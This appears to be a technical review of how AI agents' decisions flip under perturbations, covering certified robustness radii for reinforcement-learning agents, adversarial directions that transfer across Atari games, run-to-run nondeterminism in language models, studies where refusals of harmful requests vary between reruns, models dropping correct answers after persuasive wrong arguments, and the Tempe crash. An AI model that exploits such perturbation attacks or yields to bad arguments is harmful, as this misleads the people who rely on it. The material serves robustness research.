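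With σ = 0.1, u₁ = 0.7 and u₂ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.026. If the tester draws 10,000 samples and wants 95% confidence in each estimate, the cautious values are 0.688 and 0.512, and the radius drops to 0.023. With 100 samples, the allowance for sampling error is 0.12 on each side. The cautious value for the runner-up is then higher than the one for the best action, so there is no certificate.

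More noise makes the scores smoother, but it also blurs the differences between states, which can shrink the gap between the scores. Doubling σ to 0.2 would double the radius if the averages stayed at 0.7 and 0.5, but if they moved to 0.55 and 0.5, the radius would fall to 0.013. The best σ varies by task. Wu and colleagues found that σ could be as high as 1.0 on the Atari game Freeway, while values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the agents they tested on Pong.

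The radius also depends on the recorded range of Q-values. Q-values of 7 and 5 give the radius of 0.026 above when the range is 0 to 10, but about 0.008 when it is 0 to 100. An extreme Q-value in a distant state can therefore weaken the certificate for this decision, even though nothing about the decision itself has changed.

The guarantee applies only to the averaged agent. A lender that certified that agent but deployed the original network, to avoid running the network thousands of times per decision, would have no guarantee.

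### How much of an agent's behaviour researchers could certify

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on four Atari games, allowing every pixel to change by up to 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their certificate gives a yes or no for changes of that size, whereas the method of Wu and colleagues gives a distance for each state. The certificate applies to the unmodified network and has no sampling error, but the tester needs access to the network's weights.

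They compared ordinary agents with agents they had trained to keep the same action under perturbation. Some of the robust agents learned from perturbations found by a search, and others from bounds given by convex relaxation. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes.

| Agent and game | Score without perturbation | Score under a search for flips | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Pong | 21 | −21 | 0% |
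| Trained with search, Pong | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| Trained with relaxation, Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Trained with relaxation, Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Trained with relaxation, BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| Trained with relaxation, RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

On Pong, neither agent had any certified actions, yet the search-trained agent kept a perfect score and the ordinary agent lost every point. Agents with a certification rate of zero can therefore behave very differently. The search may have missed disturbances that would have changed the search-trained agent's action, or there may have been none and the proof method was too conservative to show it. On RoadRunner, more than half of the actions lacked a certificate, yet the search did no measurable damage.

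The high rates come from agents trained with the same kind of bound that the later proof uses. Part of the improvement may be that these networks became easier to analyse. Robust training also lowered the score without perturbation on Freeway, from 34 for the ordinary agent to 30 for the certified one.

Wu and colleagues applied their method to nine ways of training an agent, on Pong, Freeway, the pole-balancing task CartPole and a highway-driving simulation. RadialRL, which trains against worst-case perturbations, gave the largest certified radii on Freeway, and Zhang and colleagues' relaxation-based training gave the largest on Pong. The radii on Pong also rose and fell in a regular cycle during play, so one average radius per agent would hide the moments when a small disturbance matters most.

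### Actions on a continuous scale

An agent that sets an interest rate might choose 7.30% for one application and 7.31% for an almost identical one. If every change of action counts as a flip, the agent's radius is zero nearly everywhere, and it is impossible to certify that the action will stay the same. A useful guarantee instead limits how much the action can change, for example to 0.1 percentage points for any error of up to 10 credit-score points.

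Zhang and colleagues computed limits of this kind for five simulated control tasks. The limits were a few times tighter for their robustly trained agents than for the baselines.

A small change in the action can still lead to a large loss in value over a long sequence. For agents that choose actions at random from a set of probabilities, Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss is at most a constant times the largest shift in those probabilities. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1, that constant is about 19,800. Values can only range from −100 to 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if the largest shift is below about one percentage point.

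### From single actions to total reward

In 2021, Wu and colleagues certified the total reward of smoothed agents, a year after Zhang and colleagues thought such certification impossible in most reinforcement-learning tasks because the environments are so complex. In a deterministic environment, a disturbance smaller than every certified radius along a run changes no action, so the reward stays the same. For larger disturbances, Wu and colleagues list the actions that could occur at each step, follow every resulting run, and take the lowest reward.

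In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier reward bounds are loose and only cover perturbations measured by Euclidean length. They compare the probability distributions of whole runs with and without a perturbation, then solve for the lowest average reward that the difference allows. Their method also covers perturbations to observations measured by the sum of absolute changes, and perturbations to actions.

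An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore extend the method to agents that dislike risk. They replace the average total reward, E[X], with

(1/β) × log E[exp(βX)], with β below zero.

For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so when β is negative, a more variable outcome has a lower value. An even chance of 0 or 10 has an average of 5, but at β = −0.1 its value is 3.8. The certificate is a lower bound on this quantity for all perturbations up to a given total size.

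Li and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated spacecraft landing and a simplified problem of when to replace a machine. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, particularly for large perturbations, but too much caution lowered it again. To make the problem solvable, Li and colleagues assume, as Mu and colleagues do, that the whole perturbation falls on the first observation, and their guarantee for errors spread over many steps depends on that simplification.

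Even in this recent work, the certified agents operate in small simulations. The bounds also concern the overall outcome, so an agent could change its action often and still meet them if the changes did little harm.

### One disturbance that flips many states

A radius describes only one state. A tester who measures the radius in 1,000 states still doesn't know whether a single error could change the action in all of them or whether each state would need a different error.

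Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a direction in which the decision boundary was close in one randomly chosen state, then applied it to every state of a separate episode and to a different game. As a control, Korkmaz added random noise of the same length, and kept the length small enough for the noise to have little effect.

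The results show how much score the agent lost, on a scale where 0 is no loss and 1 is the loss from taking the worst action every time. Random noise caused losses of 0.03 to 0.08. A single direction, computed with the more consistent of two methods, caused losses of 0.52 to 1.0 in the game it came from and 0.31 to 0.99 in a different game. The other method gave erratic results, and its directions sometimes caused no more loss than noise.

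In several games, the shared direction pushed the agent towards the same action in many states. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions changed to the same action, compared with 38% in BankHeist and 35% in JamesBond. In JamesBond, the shared direction did far more damage (0.61) than directions computed separately for each state (0.10). The separate directions changed the agent's choices to a variety of actions, while the shared one repeatedly forced an action that stopped the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles.

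Linear scores illustrate how one direction can change the action in many states. A perturbation along the weights of action b changes b's score by the same amount in every state. If b's weights are not too similar to those of its rivals, a large enough perturbation lifts b above them in all the states where it trailed by a limited amount. Korkmaz concludes that agents rely on fragile features that different games share. The experiments are consistent with this, but all the agents were variants of one Q-learning design playing Atari games, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

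Directions from ordinary agents also worked on agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust method, with scores of 0.40 on RoadRunner, 0.76 on BankHeist and 1.0 on Pong. The Pong score is consistent with the certificates for that game because Korkmaz trained separate agents and limited the perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel. A certificate also covers only perturbations up to a specified size.

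Flips in different states are therefore not independent. Suppose the nearest flip for each of 1,000 loan decisions is a 30-point drop in credit score. A faulty data feed that lowers every score by 40 points would flip all of them at once. So a tester should record the direction of each nearest flip as well as its distance, and try a disturbance found in one state on many others.

### When a large radius misleads

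The radius depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the loan agent's p also rises by 0.002 for every extra 100 dollars of monthly income. The radius at p = 0.78 is then 13.4 if income is measured in hundreds of dollars and 30 if it is measured in single dollars, although the agent and the applicant are the same.

The radius also depends on how the tester measures size. With income in hundreds of dollars, the radius is 10 if size means the largest change to any one input, and 15 if it means the sum of the changes. Radii from studies that use different measures therefore can't be meaningfully compared. One remedy is to divide each input by the error a lender could realistically expect in it. If credit scores are typically off by 20 points and incomes by 500 dollars, the Euclidean radius becomes 1.3 typical errors, which is easier to interpret than 30 and much less reassuring.

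An agent can have a large radius because it ignores the observation. For example, an agent that approves every loan has an infinite radius. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the best policy earns a value of 100 with accurate observations and 0 when an adversary can swap them. A policy that chooses at random is unaffected by any perturbation, but it earns 50 in both cases, half the achievable value.

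A certificate also doesn't establish that the action is right, because it doesn't check the costs the agent assumes. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, certify safety directly. (This is a different Wu from the first author of *CROP*.) They work out which actions the agent could take at each step under a given size of perturbation, simulate where those actions lead, and check that none reaches an unsafe state such as a crash. A flip between two safe actions is acceptable, and an agent that crashes without any perturbation gets a certified size of zero. The method requires a simulator and a definition of unsafe, and a lender may have neither.

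Finally, the allowed set may leave out the errors that actually happen. A certificate covering errors of up to 20 points in the credit score would be valid for the loan at 0.78. But an outdated record that gives 672 instead of 712 is off by 40 points, which lowers p to 0.74 and makes the agent escalate. An error such as a missing value or a renamed field can't be measured in points. When a language model reads the application as text, there is also no obvious way to measure the difference between two phrasings. A tester can instead choose a set of rewordings that should not matter and count how often the action changes.

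## How often language-model agents change their action

Suppose an agent approves a loan application, then escalates it after a tester rewords it. The new wording may not be the cause, because the agent might also have changed its action if the tester had rerun the original text. To measure the effect of rewording, a tester therefore needs to compare how many times the action changes after rewording with how many times it changes when the same text is rerun. Reruns often produce some changes even at temperature zero.

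### Repeating an identical prompt

Rounding differences between batch sizes or types of chip usually don't change a model's text, because the most probable token is well ahead of the others. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception. Two runs on one question gave the same text until the next word could be "know" or "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Both runs used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, so the first continued with "know" and the second with "have".

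The difference between two logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. "Know" led by ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, in one run and trailed by about 0.0002 in the other. The model ran in BF16, which can store numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the logits were in that range, the 0.125 lead was one rounding step.

Rounding matters most for tokens with probabilities near 50%. If a token's logit rises by a small amount δ while the others stay fixed, its probability p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a token at 50% gains about 2.5 percentage points, while a token at 99% gains about 0.1 percentage points.

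Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts on four models and several types of chip, using exam questions in batches of 2 to 16. They compared runs only up to the first token that differed, so that the probabilities always followed the same text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, those near 0 and 1 varied much less, and the variation was about the same size in all four models. They infer that some models' text varies more than others' because more of their tokens fall in the middle range, or because their answers are longer. A middling probability isn't enough for a flip under greedy decoding, though, because a token at 60% is at least 20 points ahead of any other.

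The gap between the top two logits is a better guide to whether a choice will change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers ran each text twice alone, the second time as a control, and then in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 next-token choices, 62 (0.19%) changed in the batch and none changed in the control. All 62 had a gap below 0.05. Only 4.3% of the choices had gaps that small, and about 4.4% of those changed. The largest shift in any gap was 0.086, so no choice with a gap wider than that could have changed.

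The number format matters far more than the batch size. In another run over the same number of choices, 320 changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32, a 32-bit format. The size of the disturbance barely changed between batch sizes of 2 and 64.

A tester can also miss the effect by trying only one text length. In one comparison, batching changed nothing for 512-token texts at any of the three batch sizes, but it changed the gap at more than half of the steps for 256-token texts. The chip's software probably added the numbers in the same order at every batch size for the longer texts. A lender that tested only 512-token applications could conclude that its agent is perfectly repeatable and then see its decisions flip on shorter ones.

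Small shifts can add up to large differences in test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran models under all 12 combinations of two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, accuracy on the 30-problem AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points (about three problems) in BF16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reasons much more briefly, the standard deviation was 1.7 points in BF16. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

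These measurements concern tokens and test scores, but different words can still lead to the same action. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) compares changes in text with changes in decision by testing whether models refuse harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five repeats for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The decision whether to refuse changed far less often than the text, on 5.1% of requests for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen.

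### Checking close calls or training them away

Running a model in FP32 prevented every flip in the test above but took roughly twice the memory and computation. MarginGate, a 2026 method described in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, uses the fast computation by default and recomputes a step in a fixed order only when the gap between the top two logits falls below a threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B, this made whole answers repeatable while recomputing 18.56% of the steps.

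The same paper tests whether training can make close calls rarer. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

λ × max(0, m − gap)

Here m is the gap the designer wants, and λ sets the weight of the penalty, which is zero once the gap reaches m. The researchers measured how much batching shifts the gap and set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of these shifts, by the same reasoning as the 2e rule. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty.

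| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ between batches of 1 and 32 | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Tokens that flip, out of about 30,000 | 197 | 128 |
| Median gap at the tokens that flip | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy on the problems | 35.9% | 33.1% |

Training with the penalty made close calls rarer but did not reduce the hardware's disturbance. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, and the widest gap at a flip was 0.625, compared with 0.5 without the penalty. A system such as MarginGate would therefore still need about the same threshold to catch every flip, although it would recheck fewer steps. The benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming tasks, and the researchers trained only models of up to about half a billion parameters.

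The penalty also widens the lead of whichever token is ahead, even if that token is wrong. An agent that uses token probabilities to decide whether to escalate would probably become overconfident and, without recalibration, escalate too rarely.

### How to count flips

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the action changes under a stated set of perturbations or repeated runs. It depends heavily on what counts as a change. Suppose an agent approves a particular loan in 95% of runs and escalates it in 5%, independently each time. If a change means that two runs differ, the probability of a change is 9.5%, but if it means that any of ten runs differ, the probability is about 40%.

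| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Single runs that differ from the usual action | 5% |
| Pairs of runs that differ from each other | 9.5% |
| Sets of 5 runs with any difference | 23% |
| Sets of 20 runs with any difference | 64% |

A rate from a study that looks for any difference across 20 runs can't be compared with a rate from a study that checks pairs of runs.

A small number of repeats can also miss a flip. For this loan, the chance of seeing no escalation in 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one escalation. If 20 runs show no flip, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, because an agent with that rate would produce 20 matching runs about 5% of the time. Running 1,000 different loans twice each gives a good estimate of the average flip rate, but it doesn't identify which loans are unstable.

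Repeats also provide a baseline for testing the effect of rewording. If the action changes for 4% of loans when the tester reruns the same text, and for 10% after a rewording, the rewording accounts for about 6 of those 10 percentage points.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses a related measure, outcome consistency, which is based on whether the agent succeeds at a task. For one task it is

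(2 × success rate − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores (1 − 1)² = 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.8² = 0.64. The formula is equivalent to 1 minus twice the chance that two runs have different outcomes. At a success rate of 90%, that chance is 18%, and 1 − 0.36 is again 0.64. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time also scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1.

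With few runs, the score is too high on average. With the paper's five runs per task, an agent with a true success rate of 50% has an expected score of 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. At a true success rate of 90%, the expected score is 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Outcome consistency is also a poor measure of whether an agent repeats its actions. If the loan agent checks the credit file before approving in one run and skips the check in another, both runs may count as successes. If it wrongly approves in one run and wrongly declines in another, both count as failures, so the outcomes are scored as consistent.

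The paper therefore measures actions separately, comparing how often each type of action occurs and in what order across runs. It tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low across the models, and agents repeated their mix of actions more reliably than the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of those models' variation may come from ordinary sampling.

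### Borderline cases and clear ones

If flips happen where two actions score almost equally, a test should find more of them in borderline cases than in clear ones. Rhodes (2026) made this comparison in *Not Self-Decidable*. A model had to label conditions taken from rules for AI agents, financial firms and others, saying whether a fixed check could settle each one ("logs are retained for twenty-four months") or whether it needed judgment ("the disclosure is adequate").

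Rhodes had no direct measure of how close each choice was, so the study used disagreement between models instead. A condition counted as clear if four models all gave it the same label, and as borderline if they didn't. Each model then labelled the condition again in several neutral rewordings, at temperature zero. The flip rate was the share of conditions on which a model contradicted its own label. Fixed templates produced one set of rewordings, which covered 172 borderline and 60 clear conditions. A language model wrote the other set, which covered 134 borderline and 48 clear conditions.

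| Model | Templates: borderline | Templates: clear | Paraphrases: borderline | Paraphrases: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

The results for Opus fit the prediction under both kinds of rewording. Variation between repeated runs is unlikely to explain them, because Opus repeated 99% of its labels when Rhodes reran the original test months later. GPT-4o repeated 97.2%.

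The other results are more mixed. Under the templates, Llama flipped more often on clear conditions, and GPT-4o was the least stable model. Under paraphrase, GPT-4o was the most stable model on borderline conditions. Rhodes suggests that it looked stable there because it gave the same answer, that judgment was needed, almost every time.

The definition of borderline may also explain some of the noise. If one model confidently disagrees with the other three, the condition counts as borderline for all four, even if the choice is not close for any of them. The study measures a labelling task, not an agent's actions, although an agent that sorts rules this way would then choose between running a check and asking for a judgment.

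Larsen tested refusals on a larger scale, with 876 harmful requests and four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

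Most of those requests still had a strong majority, and only 14.3% of all requests had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20. A single response agreed with the majority label 92.5% of the time, which slightly overstates agreement because the response is itself one of the 20. Responses varied much more at higher temperature. By a different judge's labels, five repeats disagreed on 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1.

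Unclear cases were again less stable. Of the copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, meaning they got fewer than 16 matching labels, while none of the self-harm requests were. The exact rates are doubtful, because those for copyright, hacking and misinformation alone imply about 132 unstable requests, unless the categories overlap, while the overall rate for Llama implies 125. Larsen also finds that models are less stable on requests they comply with more often. This is partly true by definition, because when a model refuses most requests every time, a request it sometimes complies with counts as unstable.

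### What counts as a small perturbation

When an agent changes its action after a task is reworded, the change looks like a fault only if the rewording kept the task's meaning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests the effect of rewording with five paraphrases of each task. It reports accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Models differed widely on this score, although most performed well when tools broke or data formats changed.

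A ratio of accuracies can miss changes in outcome that cancel out. Suppose the loan agent handles 60 of 100 applications correctly. If a rewording makes it fail on 10 of those and succeed on 10 others, the accuracy is still 60% and the score is a perfect 1, although 20 outcomes changed.

A counterargument is a different kind of perturbation because it adds content. At p = 0.78, the odds that the loan agent's prediction is right are about 3.5 to 1, and the 0.75 threshold is 3 to 1. If the agent reads an argument against approval that is 1.2 times as likely to appear when the prediction is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to just under 3 to 1, and the agent should escalate. An agent that never changed its action in response to arguments would be ignoring evidence.

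Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how seven models respond to arguments for wrong answers. They had each model write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, the model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. Across 2,052 questions on 57 subjects, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers.

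These rates measure how much weight a model gives to a bad argument, and every flip is an error because the first answer was right. They therefore can't be compared with flip rates under paraphrase. A low flip rate after bad arguments could mean that the model recognises them as bad or that it ignores all arguments.

One comparison in the study is closer to a small perturbation because it changed only the stated source of the arguments. Nikeghbal and colleagues repeated the test with the same arguments for the wrong answer and added a note that the model had written them itself in an earlier session. The average flip rate rose by 7.1 percentage points, and the rate for Qwen3.5-4B rose by 18.7 points.

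*AgentPerturb* mixes changes that should affect an agent's action with changes that shouldn't. It uses 12 kinds of edit, each of which removes needed information, adds irrelevant information or introduces an error in one of four parts of a task (the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the description of the tools). It applies all 12 to 25 tasks from each of two sets, APEX-Agents (professional work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (long tasks in software applications).

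All ten models scored lower on average after the edits, on both sets. The average fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. Models with similar scores on the original tasks sometimes lost very different amounts. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0 to 80.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

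These are losses in score, so they don't show how often the agent changed its action. When an edit removed information, the agent often had to ask the user for it before it could finish. In those cases changing its action was correct, and an agent that carried on as before would fail. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request lowered the score far more than any other edit.

Each model also ran each version of a task only once, so the study can't separate the effect of an edit from run-to-run variation. On the 25 original Toolathlon tasks, one extra success adds 4 points, which is more than the 3.7 points Claude Opus 5 lost. Chance alone probably doesn't explain why all ten models lost points on both sets, but it could easily change their order.

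The designers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after an edit but had succeeded without it. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It clearly stated a problem in only one run, and then stopped without asking the user.

### How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the grader

Some of these flips may be changes in the grading rather than in the agent's behaviour. The refusal study partly supports this. When Larsen replaced the first judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and regraded the same responses, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 27.3%.

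The measured flip rate also depends on the labels. With three labels and the Haiku judge, it averaged 24.9% over the four models. With two labels, it was 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance and 11.4% if it counted as refusal. For the two models whose responses both judges had labelled, Larsen also recalculated the rate using only the responses on which the judges agreed, and it dropped from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter may remove real flips too, because judges tend to disagree about the borderline responses that an unstable model produces.

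Responses with exactly the same text give the most direct evidence of grading error, because any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Haiku gave different labels to 0.44% of such pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and to 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Even small error rates matter because a request counts as unstable if just one of its 20 labels differs. If every label were equally likely to be wrong, grading errors alone would make about 4% of stable requests look unstable for Llama and about 31% for Qwen.

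Llama's measured rate of 27.3% is far above 4%, so most of its instability is probably real, even if the judge makes more errors on varied responses than on repeated ones. Qwen's measured rate of 26.3% is below what evenly spread grading errors would produce. The errors are probably concentrated in a few ambiguous requests, which would reduce their effect on the rate, but Qwen's rate is still much weaker evidence than Llama's that the model itself is unstable.

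Vague instructions can also inflate the results. When Rhodes gave the four models a longer rubric with a decision procedure and worked examples, they disagreed on 34% of the conditions from the EU AI Act, down from 65%. But across the EU and financial rules, only 57.7% of the newly unanimous labels matched the reference labels, which another language model had assigned. A model that always answered "checkable" would have matched 74.6% on the same conditions. A tester who rewrites the instructions until the flips disappear may therefore end up with an agent that is consistently wrong.

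For agents that act through tools, a tester can avoid much of the grading problem by comparing the tool calls. If one run calls the approval tool and another calls the escalation tool, no judge has to interpret the difference. The arguments passed to a tool are harder to compare, because two messages to an applicant can use different words and have the same effect. If a judge is still needed, the tester can give it the same response several times and report both the flip rate and how often the judge's label changes.

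## Flips in a sequence of decisions

Tests of refusals and rule labels measure one choice at a time. An agent working through a task makes many choices, each dependent on its earlier actions, so an early flip can change every later situation it faces. An agent that faces the same question repeatedly can also switch back and forth if the situation stays close to a boundary, and each switch may waste time or discard information.

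### How an early flip spreads

Suppose the loan agent can open either the credit record or the income record first, and the two options score almost the same. If it opens the credit record first, p rises to 0.80 and it approves the loan without opening the income record. If it opens the income record first, p falls to 0.72 and it escalates. If the agent's scores are right, the two orders are about equally good on average over many applicants. But this applicant's result depends on which of the two nearly tied options the agent picks.

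A single different token can have this effect in a language-model agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how early two runs of the same task first differ. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a software project and automated tests check the fix. Three models attempted every task ten times at each of two temperatures in each of two scaffolds (programs that run the model's commands and return the results), for a total of 60,000 runs.

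Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, setting the temperature to zero only delayed the median first difference from token 5, at the recommended temperature, to token 56.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to part of Django, a framework for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. The model then planned to search for the relevant class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

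This is one example, and the researchers didn't swap the wording to test whether it caused the failure. Many early differences don't change the outcome. In the other scaffold, at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 47.1% in none. So about 63% of tasks had the same outcome every time, even though sampling at that temperature almost guarantees different text. The other 37% succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

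*AgentGA* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents that write and improve code over many turns. Two runs that differ only in which file they read first can end up searching in quite different directions, and each tends to keep refining the direction it started in.

### Where tool calls diverge

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared tool calls instead of text. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 traces (records of the calls in a run). The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

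The models were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. They were less consistent in the arguments they passed to the tools, with two runs sharing an average of 69% of their argument values at the same step. The figure was 52% on four deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 72% on the others. When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time.

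That last figure is weak evidence that early calls are especially unstable, because most of the tasks were short. Even those rated hard took only three calls on average. If the first difference were equally likely at each of three calls, 67% of first differences would fall in the first two. Yagubyan recommends checking the first two calls of each run against a reference run, but in this study that check would have missed the 40% of first differences that came later.

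The argument measure also exaggerates some differences. It compares calls by step number, so one extra call at the start misaligns all the later ones, and it counts "Alice" and "alice" as different values. Correctness was significantly related to the consistency of the tool sequence but not to that of the arguments. Combinations of model and task with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, and the rest 61.2%. Hard tasks could cause both the varied sequences and the failures, so the comparison doesn't show that making an agent more consistent would make it more accurate.

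The study is small, with a single independent author and three or four tasks in each category. It used one system prompt and a temperature of 1, so sampling probably explains much of the variation. It used fixed patterns rather than human judges to decide which runs were correct. Several strategies counted as correct for ambiguous requests, so lower consistency on them isn't necessarily a fault.

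### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

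The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was generally to travel along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as standing still. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

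| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
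| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, and at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

Uber's group had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very rapid increase in braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software didn't alert the operator when the second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. It didn't brake as hard as it was allowed to, because the design reserved maximum braking for cases in which it could still prevent the crash. The operator began to steer 0.02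 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### What the flips caused and what the design caused

The changes of class were harmful because the software discarded the record of the woman's movement each time. Her successive positions led across the road towards the car's lane, so software that kept them could have predicted that she was crossing, even while her class kept changing. After the crash, Uber's group changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes.

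Even a stable class would not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had lasted long enough for the software to use her recent positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. The software also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

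The rules for emergency braking were a separate design choice. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 27 metres at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s². Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. The limit therefore ruled out stopping in time, although even 21 metres leaves almost no allowance for the time the brakes take to build up force. Braking at the limit immediately would still have reduced the impact speed.

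Uber's group had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's updated software also avoided the crash in a simulation, but the update changed both path prediction and emergency braking, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

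The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make the impact less severe.

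The NTSB listed three contributing failures by Uber's group: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The stated probable cause does not include the changing classifications, but the NTSB also found that Uber's group had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limitations, including its inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path.

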